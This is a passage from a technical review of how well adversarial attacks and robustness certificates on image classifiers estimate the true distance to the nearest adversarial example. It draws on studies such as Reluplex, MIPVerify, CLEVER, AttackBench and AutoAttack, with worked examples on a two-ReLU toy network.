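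By this standard the pool does very well, with an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. A less accurate attack can still be more predictable. On CIFAR-10, random noise overshoots the true distance by 1,207%, but its R² is 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the fast gradient sign method, which overshoots by only 32%.

A straight line fitted to the attack distances sometimes overestimates the true distance and sometimes underestimates it. Overestimates are more dangerous for a defence, because it may then accept an unsafe input. Marro and Lombardi therefore also fitted cautious lines, which were meant to overestimate the true distance for only 1% of images. They fitted each line on four-fifths of the images and tested it on the rest. With the strong settings, the lines overestimated the distance for 0.9% to 1.2% of the test images, depending on the network. With the faster settings,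 the rate for one CIFAR-10 network was 4.1%.

They also fitted lines that should lie above the true distance for 99% of images. These were less reliable, and on one MNIST network only 90% of the true distances were below the line.

The corrected distance is a radius estimate, so it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, and it doesn't come with an adversarial example at that distance. The larger problem is that Marro and Lombardi fitted the correction separately for each network, using that network's exact distances, which nobody can compute for a large network. The overshoot ranged from 0.26% on one network to 8.76% on another, so a correction learned on a small network might be wrong for a large one, and there would be no exact distances to check it against. Marro and Lombardi caution that their results may not hold for other data or other defended networks.

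### Good averages and bad cases

The average overshoot of 4% and the individual overshoots of 67% come from studies that measured different things. The main difference is that Carlini and colleagues tested one attack, while Marro and Lombardi used the best of seven. When Marro and Lombardi ran the Carlini–Wagner attack alone on MNIST, it overshot by 17.5%. The comparable figure for Carlini and colleagues' ordinary network, based on average L∞ distances, is 10.5%. So easier networks or a better version of that attack do not explain the newer study's lower overall figure.

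Carlini's group also scored each target label separately, whereas Marro and Lombardi accepted any wrong label. Suppose the nearest 4 is at distance 0.10 and the nearest 1 is at 0.11, and a targeted attack finds a 4 at 0.14 and a 1 at 0.11. The targeted overshoots are 40% and 0%, which average 20%. If any wrong label counts, the attack distance is 0.11 and d* is 0.10, so the overshoot is 10%. The error on the 4 matters less because the nearest 1 is almost as close. Accepting any wrong label helps less if the attack does badly on every target, as it seems to have done on the digit 9.

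An average also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. An average overshoot of 4% could mean 4% on every image, or 80% on one image in twenty and none on the others.

In the worst cases, AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) tested it on 40 correctly classified MNIST images for each of three networks. The paper first used AutoAttack to find an adversarial example under L∞, then used a verifier to search for a nearer one with the same wrong label, reducing the permitted distance by 2% at a time. Each search ended when the verifier proved that no such example existed or reached a 30-minute limit.

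The verifier found a nearer adversarial example than the attack did in 53.3% of the 120 cases. The distance fell by 26.3% on average, with a median of 22% and a maximum of 58%, apparently counting only the cases that improved. Equivalently, the attack's distance was too large by a median of 28% and a maximum of 138%. These are minimum figures, because some searches may have run out of time and an example with a different wrong label might have been closer still.

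This result is much worse than that of Marro and Lombardi's pool. One possible reason is that AutoAttack normally tests a fixed radius, so its distance depends on how finely the user searches over radii. The networks were also different. But the result shows that running several attacks doesn't guarantee a small overshoot on each image. A varied pool can estimate a network's average distance well and still be far off on a particular image.

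### Cases the solver did not finish

All these scores depend on how researchers treat inputs for which the solver ran out of time. Carlini and colleagues report separate averages for the finished searches and for all 90. On the ordinary network under L∞, the average gap is 11.6% for the 38 finished searches and 6.0% for all 90.

The second figure is lower because it uses the last upper limit from each unfinished search as if it were the true distance. Combining the two averages shows how little the unfinished searches contributed:

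| Network and distance | Unfinished searches | Average gap, finished | Average gap, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 52 | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 84 | 34.9% | 1.0% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 9 | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 26 | 6.3% | 0.1% |

The last column measures how much Reluplex had improved on the attack before time ran out. If it hadn't found a nearer example, the recorded gap was zero, however large the true gap was. The 6.0% is therefore a lower bound on the average gap over all 90 searches.

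Leaving out the unfinished cases can also bias the score, in a direction that is hard to predict. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack distance averaged 0.042 in the finished searches and about 0.078 in the unfinished ones, so the finished searches aren't a representative sample. If relative gaps are larger for nearby examples, as the L1 results suggest, the finished searches make the attack look worse than it is. But Zhang and colleagues note that even small networks have inputs for which PGD finds no adversarial example and the best verifier finds no proof. If some of these inputs have an adversarial example in range, leaving them out makes PGD look better than it is.

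Marro and Lombardi left out the cases without a proven minimum, which left 56% to 100% of the cases, depending on the network. The missing cases probably didn't change the averages much. MIPVerify solved every case for the three CIFAR-10 C networks, where the pool's overshoot was 2.1%, 3.1% and 2.4%, close to the average for all nine networks. The highest overshoot on MNIST, 8.76%, came from a network on which MIPVerify had solved 97% of the cases. However, the networks with few missing cases may also have been easier for the attacks.

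A better approach is to report a range, because the true distance for an unsolved input lies between the solver's lower bound and the distance to the nearest known adversarial example. Suppose an attack overshoots by 5% on each of eight solved inputs. On two unsolved inputs, the attack found the nearest known example, at a distance of 0.10, and the solver's lower bound is 0.08. The overshoot on each unsolved input is then between 0% and 25%, so the average over all ten is between 4% and 9%.

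The range of possible miss rates can be wide. Tjeng and colleagues tested PGD at radius 0.1 on a different MNIST network, trained with another certified method. Excluding images the network already misclassified, PGD found adversarial examples for 7.33% of the test set and MIPVerify for 10.18%. MIPVerify ran out of time on a further 16.45%. PGD therefore missed at least 28% of the images that had adversarial examples, and the figure could have been as high as 72% if all the unresolved images had them too.

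### Newer attacks

Most of the attacks in these comparisons date from 2019 or earlier. Marro and Lombardi made it easy to test newer ones by publishing their results as the *UG100 Dataset* (2022), which is also available as a Python package, *UG100*. The dataset contains the distance that each attack found for about 2,300 images, together with MIPVerify's bounds and solving times. Researchers can score a new attack by running it on the same images and networks and comparing its distances with the exact ones. For unsolved images, the bounds give a range for the exact distance.

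Few researchers, if any, seem to have used the dataset this way. The 2022 AutoAttack test may still be the most recent direct comparison between a widely used attack and a verifier's distances.

Newer work tends to cover either attacks or exact distances. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. It limited how often each attack could query the network, and found that only a few attacks outperformed the rest. But it judged attacks against the smallest distance any of them found, which may be larger than the true distance d*. If that smallest distance is 4% above d*, an attack whose distance is 5% larger again is 9.2% above d*, since 1.05 × 1.04 = 1.092.

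In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn used verifiers to study how the distance to the nearest adversarial example varies across a network's inputs. They were studying network robustness, but distances like these could also be used to score attacks. They report that complete verification required a lot of computation on some networks for CIFAR and for German traffic signs, which limited the precision of their results.

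Testing the best attacks from AttackBench on the UG100 networks would need no new exact computation, and Marro and Lombardi's faster pool took only eight hours on a desktop computer. The results would still apply only to small networks. None of Marro and Lombardi's CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of unattacked test images correctly.

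## How accurate are estimates of the safe radius?

A certified radius may be far below the true distance d*, but it can't exceed d* unless the proof is wrong. A radius estimate, such as an attack distance corrected by regression, has no proof and can be too high or too low. On the few small networks where researchers have compared both with exact distances, the best certified radii from incomplete verifiers averaged about 40% of d*. CLEVER, a widely discussed estimate, averaged about 55%, but on some other networks it exceeded the distance to a known adversarial example.

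### A certified radius by interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic, which MIPVerify uses for its first bounds, can certify a radius on its own. Tjeng and colleagues find the lowest value of a weighted sum by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit.

The two-ReLU network has the margin 1.125 − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.45) − 7.5·ReLU(0.45 − x), and d* is 0.2 for the input 0.5. Suppose the input may move by up to r, where r is at least 0.05.

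| | Range of the ReLU's input | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU | 0.05 − r to 0.05 + r | r + 0.05 |
| Second ReLU | −0.05 − r to −0.05 + r | r − 0.05 |

Both outputs have negative weights, so the lowest possible margin uses the largest value of each:

1.125 − 2.5(r + 0.05) − 7.5(r − 0.05) = 1.375 − 10r.

This is positive for every r below 0.1375, so the certified radius is 0.1375, which is 31% less than d*.

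The loss arises, as it did at radius 0.15, because the interval bound combines the worst values of both ReLUs, even though no single input produces both. At r = 0.1375, the first ReLU's output is largest at x = 0.6375 and the second's at x = 0.3625. The smallest actual margin in this ball is 0.469, at x = 0.3625. The interval bound also subtracts the first ReLU's worst contribution from this margin. That contribution is also 0.469, so the bound is zero.

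The ranges in the table are exact. Tjeng and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic gives the best possible ranges for the first layer because the pixels can vary independently. Errors begin when a neuron combines several ReLUs that depend on the same pixels, and the widened ranges carry over to later layers. If r is below 0.05, the second ReLU is always off, and the bound of 1 − 2.5r is exact.

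For the same input, the steepest slope gives a certified radius of 0.133, slightly smaller than the one from interval arithmetic, while bound propagation gives the full 0.2. On larger networks, even bound propagation falls well short of d*.

### Certified radii against exact distances

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared certified radii with exact distances from Reluplex on two MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. They used 100 images, each with a random target label. They also certified networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, which are too large for Reluplex. The table shows average L∞ distances.

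| Network | Best certified radius | Exact distance | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0339 | unknown | 0.1291 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0243 | unknown | 0.1484 |

The best certified radius is 41% of the exact distance on the two-layer network and 36% on the three-layer network. Tjeng and colleagues tested 100 images on the same two networks and also found that the best certificate reached less than half the exact distance, with a larger gap on the deeper network.

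The best radii in the table come from linear programming. Weng and colleagues' own method, Fast-Lin, came within 7% of them on the small networks and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Fast-Lin is a form of bound propagation in which the lines above and below an unstable ReLU are parallel. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, they are

u·z/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

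The lines depend on the radius, so Fast-Lin has to search for the largest radius at which its lower bound on the margin is still positive.

An older certificate takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplies these factors together. This assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can, which becomes less realistic with each added layer. On the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, it certified an average radius of 0.0026 with two layers and 0.00007 with three.

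### How much of the gap comes from the attack?

On larger networks the exact distance is usually missing, so researchers compare certified radii with attack distances instead. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, did this to find out how far a whole family of certificates could improve. The family includes Fast-Lin and Kolter and Wong's method. All its members replace each ReLU, separately from the others, with a convex region that contains its graph. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest such region is a triangle:

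y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

No method in the family can do better than using this triangle for every ReLU, with the tightest limits l and u that the triangles in earlier layers allow. Finding those limits requires solving separate linear programmes for each neuron. The whole study used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

These are the average L∞ results for ten MNIST images on a small convolutional network trained in three ways:

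| Training | Kolter and Wong's certificate | Best certificate in the family | PGD distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| For certification | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |

The best certificate is only modestly better than the fast one. On MNIST, the PGD distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for all networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained for certification. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 times the certified radius for every network.

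Salman and colleagues describe this as a barrier for the certificates, but the attack also contributes to the gap:

attack distance / certified radius = (attack distance / d*) × (d* / certified radius).

For the networks with 20 neurons per layer, the exact distances show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the certificate. With two layers, the Carlini–Wagner distance is 1.04 times the exact distance, which is 2.43 times the best certified radius, for a total factor of 2.53. With three layers, the factors are 1.19 and 2.77, for a total of 3.30. The certificate accounts for most of the gap on both networks, and probably on Salman's ordinary networks too. But the factor of 2.8 in the first row of the table could in principle come from the attack alone.

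The gap between the certified radius and the PGD distance varies from one network to the next, which matters more for comparing defences than the gap's size. On the small convolutional network, adversarial training raised the average certified radius 4.6-fold and the PGD distance 2.9-fold. On a network with nine fully connected layers of 500 neurons, it raised the certified radius only 1.7-fold and the PGD distance 2.8-fold. Adversarial training therefore looks more effective by certified radius than by PGD distance on the convolutional network, but less effective on the fully connected one. The true increases are unknown, although the PGD distance grew by a similar factor on both networks.

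Salman and colleagues also ran MIPVerify at fixed radii, which gives the exact error under attack for some networks. The next table covers four networks with two layers of 100 neurons, each trained for certification at the radius shown. The last two columns show the parts of the gap between PGD and the certificate that lie on either side of the true error.

| Radius | Error found by PGD | True error | Error the best certificate can't exclude | Missed by PGD | Added by the certificate |
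|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 1.06 points | 2.79 points |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 2.48 points | 1.17 points |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 2.56 points | 0.32 points |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 1.32 points | 0.45 points |

At the three larger radii, most of the gap comes from PGD, so a better certificate would hardly narrow it. But these classifiers are poor, and the last one misclassifies 68% of unchanged images.

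An adversarially trained network with the same architecture shows the opposite pattern at radius 0.1. PGD found an error of 15.86%, while the best certificate guaranteed only that the error was at most 61.59%. Even with an hour per image, MIPVerify could narrow the true error only to between 16.25% and 34.37%. The certificate therefore overestimates the error by at least 27 percentage points, which accounts for more than half of the 46-point gap between its figure and PGD's.

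### Why training for certification narrows the gap

Kolter and Wong's training lowers a certified upper limit on the loss over the whole ball, not just the loss on examples an attack has found. Gradient descent can lower this limit by making the network more robust or by choosing weights that make the certificate tighter. One way to tighten the certificate is to keep more ReLUs stable (always on or always off), because it doesn't have to approximate those.

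In the two-ReLU network, the interval bound is exact until the ball around the input 0.5 reaches the bend at 0.45, which happens at a radius of 0.05. Moving the bend to 0.3 would make the bound exact up to a radius of 0.2.

The benefit is greatest at the radius used in training. Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs in a network that Kolter and Wong had trained for a radius of 0.1. The number rose abruptly once the radius passed 0.102. They saw no comparable jump in two networks trained by other methods. A certificate for a network trained like Kolter and Wong's may therefore be close to exact at 0.1 and still estimate d* poorly for images whose nearest adversarial example is much farther away.

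A certificate that is loose on ordinary networks can still be useful in training. Salman and colleagues mention work that trained networks with plain interval arithmetic and reached the best certified accuracy of its time. Those networks had adapted to the certificate, so its looseness on other networks mattered little.

### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

CLEVER estimates the safe radius without proving it, so that it can handle networks of any size. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) start from the steepest-slope certificate, g(x)/L. The numerator g(x) is the margin between the current label and a target label, and L, which is hard to find, is the steepest slope of that margin anywhere in a ball around x.

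Proven upper bounds on L tend to be much too large, so CLEVER estimates L from random samples. It draws 1,024 points from a ball of radius R around the image, computes the dual norm of the gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value. It repeats this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima, each at most L.

Extreme value theory describes how such maxima behave. As the number of samples grows, the distribution of their maximum can settle into only three families of curves. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end:

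G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here G(y) is the probability that a maximum is at most y, and a is the largest value that can occur. CLEVER fits a, b and c to the 500 maxima and uses a as its estimate of L. The score is the smaller of g(x)/a and R. For an untargeted score, CLEVER repeats the procedure for every wrong label and takes the lowest result.

Two sources of error push the score in opposite directions. Even with the correct L, the score would usually be below d*, because the margin seldom falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. In the two-ReLU network, for example, the correct L gives a score of 0.133, which is below d*. But if the samples miss the part of the ball where the margin changes fastest, the estimate of L is too low and the score is too high. If the samples in the two-ReLU network included only the slope of 2.5, the score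 would be 0.4.

In this network, the samples are unlikely to miss the steep part. It contains 37.5% of the points in a ball of radius 0.2, so the chance that ten samples all miss it is less than 1%. But if it made up a millionth of the ball, there would be a 60% chance that all 512,000 samples missed it, and a curve fitted to their slopes would not reflect it.

Weng and colleagues tested how well the reverse Weibull curve fitted their maxima, and the fit passed for nearly all images. This supports the choice of curve, but the test uses only sampled slopes, so it can't confirm that the curve ends at the true L.

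The choice of R is also questionable. Weng and colleagues set R to 5 and describe drawing the points uniformly. But 99.96% of a 784-dimensional ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius, so nearly every sample is almost 5 away from the image. On their ordinary convolutional MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 1.5. CLEVER therefore mostly measures slopes well beyond the region that determines d*, and these may be steeper or shallower than the slopes near the image.

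### CLEVER scores against exact and attack distances

The two small networks from before provide the most direct check against exact distances. CLEVER's average L∞ score was 0.0428 with two layers and 0.0385 with three, which is 55% and 56% of the average exact distance. That is closer than any certificate came, but Weng and colleagues' description of the score as close to the true distance seems generous.

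Reluplex couldn't supply exact L2 distances, but the L2 estimates can be compared with certified radii. On the two-layer network, the estimate averaged 0.843 and the best certified radius averaged 0.918, so for a network this small, the certified radius was a better guide to d* than the estimate.

The original CLEVER paper covers larger networks and uses attack distances for comparison. These are some of the average L2 results for random target labels:

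| Network | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER as a share of the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.146 | 0.372 | 39% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 46% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.227 | 2.005 | 61% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLUs | 2.565 | 1.923 | 133% |

Bounded ReLUs are a defence that caps each ReLU's output. The score in the last row can't be a lower bound, because it exceeds the attack distance. The average score is at least a third too high. On the same network, the average score also exceeded the average attack distance for the other two kinds of target Weng and colleagues tried, the least likely label and the runner-up.

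Individual scores can be too high even when the average is not. On Inception-v3, the L2 score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance for 23% of images when the target was random and 25% when it was the least likely label. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, another ImageNet network, this happened for at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small. The true share of scores that are too high may be larger, since a score below the attack distance can still be above d*.

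Under L∞, none of the ImageNet scores exceeded an attack distance, but the scores were much lower than those distances. For random targets on Inception-v3, the average score was 0.002, while the average distance for the better of two attacks was 0.012.

Weng and colleagues suggest using the score to detect weak attacks. If an attack's distance is much larger than the score, a better attack may exist. But such a gap is weak evidence. On the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the Carlini–Wagner distance was 1.9 times the score but only 4% more than the true distance.

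### The dispute over masked gradients

A defence that hides the network's gradients makes many attacks fail, and CLEVER also depends on gradients. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argues that CLEVER therefore fails in the same situations as the attacks it was meant to improve on. He also objects more generally that an estimate of a bound does not guarantee that the bound holds.

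One of his examples is a staircase function, which is flat except where it jumps. The version of the two-ReLU network that first rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.2 has this shape. Its slope is zero wherever it is defined, so CLEVER would estimate L as zero and return its maximum score, R. With R = 5, the score is 25 times the true distance of 0.2 and larger than the whole range of inputs.

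Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER can handle the common kinds of masking:

- Some defences make the softmax so confident that its gradients vanish. CLEVER uses the logits, which come before the softmax. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the margin and the slope equally, so the score stays the same.
- Other defences flatten the network only near the original image. CLEVER's random samples will probably land outside that region.
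- For a step such as rounding, CLEVER can do what Athalye and colleagues' attacks do and ignore the step when computing the gradient.

They also say they designed CLEVER for people with full access to the network. CLEVER doesn't have the numerical problems that arise when an outsider estimates gradients from small changes in the output.

To test the third point, Weng and colleagues calculated L2 scores for 100 ImageNet images on a 121-layer network. They added a step that either reduced each colour channel from eight bits to three or compressed the image as a JPEG. For random targets, the average score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with fewer bits and to 0.278 with JPEG compression. Scores for the other targets fell by similar amounts, between 19% and 28%. They conclude that neither step makes the network more robust and that masking no longer inflates the score.

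This answers the staircase example, but it doesn't make the score a lower bound. In the rounded two-ReLU network, the input 0.5 has a margin of 0.75 after rounding, and the steepest slope without the rounding step is 7.5. The corrected score is therefore 0.1, which is below the true safe radius of 0.2. But if CLEVER takes the margin from the defended network, the input 0.31 also gets a score of 0.1, because it rounds to 0.4, where the margin is again 0.75. The network misclassifies everything just below 0.3, only 0.01 away, so this score is ten times the true safe radius.

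The correction assumes that the transformed image is close to the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the deleted bits are spread evenly, reducing an ImageNet image to three bits per channel shifts it by about 27 in L2, which is about a hundred times the score of 0.262. The experiment also compared the scores with the same attack distances for every transformation, so it can't show whether the scores for the transformed networks were too high.

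Exact distances on a small masked network could show whether Goodfellow's objection holds for that network. A mixed-integer programme can represent rounding with whole-number variables, so a solver could find d* without gradients. If the score were above d*, the objection would hold. If it stayed below d* for many images and several kinds of masking, the reply would be much stronger. The comparison with Reluplex doesn't test the objection, because it used ordinary networks with no masking.

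The evidence so far suggests that the reply addresses only specific kinds of masking that the evaluator already knows about, so Goodfellow's general objection still holds. The results for bounded ReLUs and Inception-v3 support it.

### Estimates with a provable error

An estimate is more useful if it comes with a limit on its error. The safe radius lies between any certified radius and any attack distance for the same input, so the midpoint of the two, like L0-TRE's estimate, can be wrong by at most half the gap between them.

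But a guaranteed error can still be large. On the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the midpoint between the best certified radius and the attack distance averages 0.056, which is 28% below the exact average, while the attack distance is 4% above the exact average. The midpoint works well when the certified radius and the attack distance are about equally far from d*, but here the certified radius is much farther away.

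For smooth networks, a limit on curvature gives a more precise estimate. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues use such a limit to derive a second lower bound. Let γ be the margin at x, b the size of its gradient there, and a an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change in the surrounding ball. Under L2, the margin at distance r is at least γ − br − ar²/2, so it can't reach zero before

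r = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a.

The same limit on curvature also yields an upper bound. If we move straight downhill, the margin at distance r is at most γ − br + ar²/2. Provided that b² is at least 2aγ, it must reach zero by

r = (b − √(b² − 2aγ)) / a.

With γ = 1, b = 5 and a = 4, the distance to the boundary is between 0.186 and 0.219. The linear estimate γ/b is 0.2, so its error is at most 0.02. If a rises to 12, the range widens to between 0.167 and 0.333. If a exceeds 12.5, there is no upper bound, because the slope might level off before the margin reaches zero. A larger margin also weakens the guarantee, so the guarantee works best for inputs close to the boundary.

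The guarantee requires a proven value of a. Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling, as in the original CLEVER, so their second-order score has no guarantee either. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations. With the runner-up label as target, the second-order score averaged 0.026 and the ordinary score 0.024, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's average distortion was 0.101. With random targets, the second-order score was worse, averaging 0.036 compared with 0.049 for the ordinary score. They didn't compare either score with exact distances.

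ReLU networks have no usable limit on curvature, because their slope jumps at every bend. A simpler check is whether any ReLU switches within the estimated distance of the input. If none does, the network is linear there and the linear estimate is exact. At x = 0.8 in the two-ReLU network, the margin is 0.25 and the slope is −2.5, so the linear estimate is 0.1. No ReLU switches between 0.7 and 0.9, so this estimate is exact. At x = 0.5, the check fails because both ReLUs switch only 0.05 away, and the linear estimate is twice the true distance.

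### Distances across a whole test set

The distribution of d* over the test set shows how many inputs have an adversarial example nearby, which an average radius doesn't. We can bound this distribution even where we don't know the individual distances. The share of inputs with d* within a given radius is at least the share that an attack fools at that radius and at most the share that a verifier can't certify.

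Salman and colleagues tested one normally trained MNIST network at three L∞ radii, which gives three points of such a distribution. The shares include the 2.05% of images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation.

| Radius | Fooled by PGD | Limits from MIPVerify | Upper limit from the best certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% |
| 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% |
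| 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% to 94.04% | 97.95% |

MIPVerify's results imply that the median distance lies between 0.03 and 0.05, because fewer than half of the images have an adversarial example within 0.03 and more than half have one within 0.05. With only PGD and the certificate, we could place it between 0.02 and 0.05. The upper part of the distribution is much less certain. Even after up to an hour of computation per image, the share of images safe at 0.05 could be anywhere from 6% to 47%.

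The distributions that Bosman and colleagues studied also rest on verifiers' proofs, which an estimate like CLEVER can't offer.

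## What can be used when the exact distance is out of reach?

No solver can compute d* for most of the networks people use, and a certified radius may be less than half the attack distance, so researchers need another way to tell whether an attack is weak. They can measure exact distances on a small network and assume that a larger one behaves similarly, or compare the attack with the best result from many others. They can also run the attack on a task known to have a solution, because they built one in or found one by brute-force search. These methods can expose a bad attack or a useless defence, but none can prove that an attack distance on a large network is close to d*.

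### Exact distances on a small network

In the 35 cases that Carlini and colleagues solved exactly on both of their 72-neuron networks, adversarial training raised the average L∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165. Their paper correctly describes this as a factor of 4.2, but also calls it an average improvement of 423%. The new distance is 423% of the old one, which is an increase of 323%.

For these cases, the result will hold against any future attack. The exact distances also show that the adversarially trained network's resistance isn't limited to the kind of attack used in training. On average, the true distance was 12.3% below the Carlini–Wagner distance on the ordinary network and 11.2% below it on the adversarially trained one. If the training had made attacks worse at finding nearby adversarial examples without moving the decision boundary, the second gap would have been much larger.

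In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training instead brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. For a typical distance of 0.039, that is a change of 0.005. This is five times the search's tolerance, so imprecision probably doesn't explain it. But each case is one image with one target label, so a shorter distance for one target doesn't necessarily reduce the image's untargeted d*. The 35 cases also come from only ten images and include only those where Reluplex finished on both networks.

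If Carlini and colleagues are right that a defence which is useless on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too, passing the small test is evidence that a defence works on a network with millions of weights. Their argument doesn't imply that a defence which fails on a small network will also fail on a large one. They mention that adversarial training can be effective in networks with sufficient capacity, and a defence that needs capacity might fail with 72 neurons and work with a million.

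Passing the small test is stronger evidence that a defence works at full scale if the test catches more of the useless ones. Suppose hypothetically that 80 of 100 proposed defences do nothing at full scale, and that the small test wrongly fails 5 of the 20 that work.

| Useless defences the test catches | Useless defences that pass | Working defences that pass | Share of passes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
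| 90% | 8 | 15 | 65% |
| 50% | 40 | 15 | 27% |

If 20% of defences work, passing a test that catches only half of the useless ones adds little evidence that a defence works. The 20% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the real rate.

The rate is probably high for defences that hide gradients or owe their results to a bug in the attack code. A solver doesn't follow gradients, so it would find that rounding the input of the two-ReLU network leaves d* at 0.2, and it would catch the same kind of failure in any network it can handle. Faults that appear only at larger sizes are harder to catch. For a linear classifier with weights of 1 and −1, the L∞ distance is the size of the score divided by the number of input values. An ImageNet image has 150,528 input values and an MNIST digit has 784, so for the same score the distance is 192 times smaller on ImageNet. A defence that works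 on MNIST could therefore fail on ImageNet.

The small-scale proof for adversarial training is consistent with the evidence from large networks, where years of attacks have only slightly lowered the method's measured robustness. A new defence has no such record of attacks, but researchers can now run the exact test on somewhat larger networks than Carlini's group could. Marro and Lombardi solved most of their cases on networks with up to about 80,000 parameters.

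### The best result of many attacks

An attack pool works on networks of any size, and adding an attack can only bring the pool's result closer to d*. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the best result from any of them. Each implementation may use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is either a forward pass through the network to compute the output or a backward pass to compute the gradient.

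The score compares areas. If we plot a network's robust accuracy against the radius, a strong attack produces a curve that falls quickly, with a small area under it. Let ρ be the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the smallest radius at which the pool leaves no image correctly classified. If A is the area under one attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A_pool is the area under the pool's curve, the attack's optimality index is

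index = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A_pool).

An attack that matches the pool on every image gets 1, and an attack that finds nothing below ε₀ gets 0. The area under a curve equals the average distance over all images, if misclassified images count as 0 and distances above ε₀ count as ε₀. For the images that the network classifies correctly, the formula therefore simplifies to

index = (ε₀ − average attack distance) / (ε₀ − average pool distance).

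An attack can score 99% on this index and still have an error larger than 1%. If the pool distances average 0.1 and the largest is 0.5, an attack that averages 0.104 scores (0.5 − 0.104)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 99%, although its average is 4% above the pool's.

The index also can't reveal an error that all the attacks share. Suppose that every attack in the pool goes downhill in the two-ReLU network and stops at the boundary at 0.9. (One input isn't enough to compute the index, because the formula then gives 0/0.)

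| Input | d* | Distance found by every attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Here ε₀ is 0.4 and both averages are 0.35, so every attack gets a perfect index of 1, even though all of them overshoot d* by 100% at 0.5. If we use the exact distances as the reference, ε₀ is 0.3 and the reference average is 0.25. The attack distance of 0.4 now counts as 0.3, so the attack average is 0.3 and the index is 0.

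The same drop occurs if somebody adds an attack that starts from the misclassified input 0.1 and finds the boundary at 0.3. The older attacks' scores fall from 1 to 0, although the attacks haven't changed. AttackBench recalculates all its scores when a new attack is added, so an attack keeps a high score only until someone adds a better one.

Capping distances at ε₀ also makes the index ignore any overshoot on the image with the largest reference distance. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.8, the exact distances are 0.2 and 0.1, so ε₀ is 0.2. The downhill attack's distance of 0.4 for the input 0.5 is then counted as 0.2, and the attack gets a perfect score even against the exact distances.

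On the CIFAR-10 networks, the best attack for each norm had an average index between 92.9% (L2) and 98.4% (L0). No attack reached 100%, so different attacks came closest on different images. Scores also depended on the implementation. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, scored 90.9% under L1 in its original implementation and about 26% in another library. The second version ran five random starts instead of one and used up its queries before trying smaller radii. A pool of attacks from one poor library could therefore give a misleadingly large reference distance.

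### AutoAttack and the attack frontier

AutoAttack, the usual reference, consists of two versions of APGD with different loss functions, an attack called FAB that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square, which needs no gradients. It reports robust accuracy at a fixed radius, but doesn't return a distance for each image or measure how much more a better attack could have found.

Scionis and colleagues propose a reference that covers every radius. They run a pool of seven attack methods with different starting points and target labels, and keep the smallest adversarial distance found for each image. They call the resulting robust accuracy curve the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve the pool can produce, but it is only an upper bound on the true curve.

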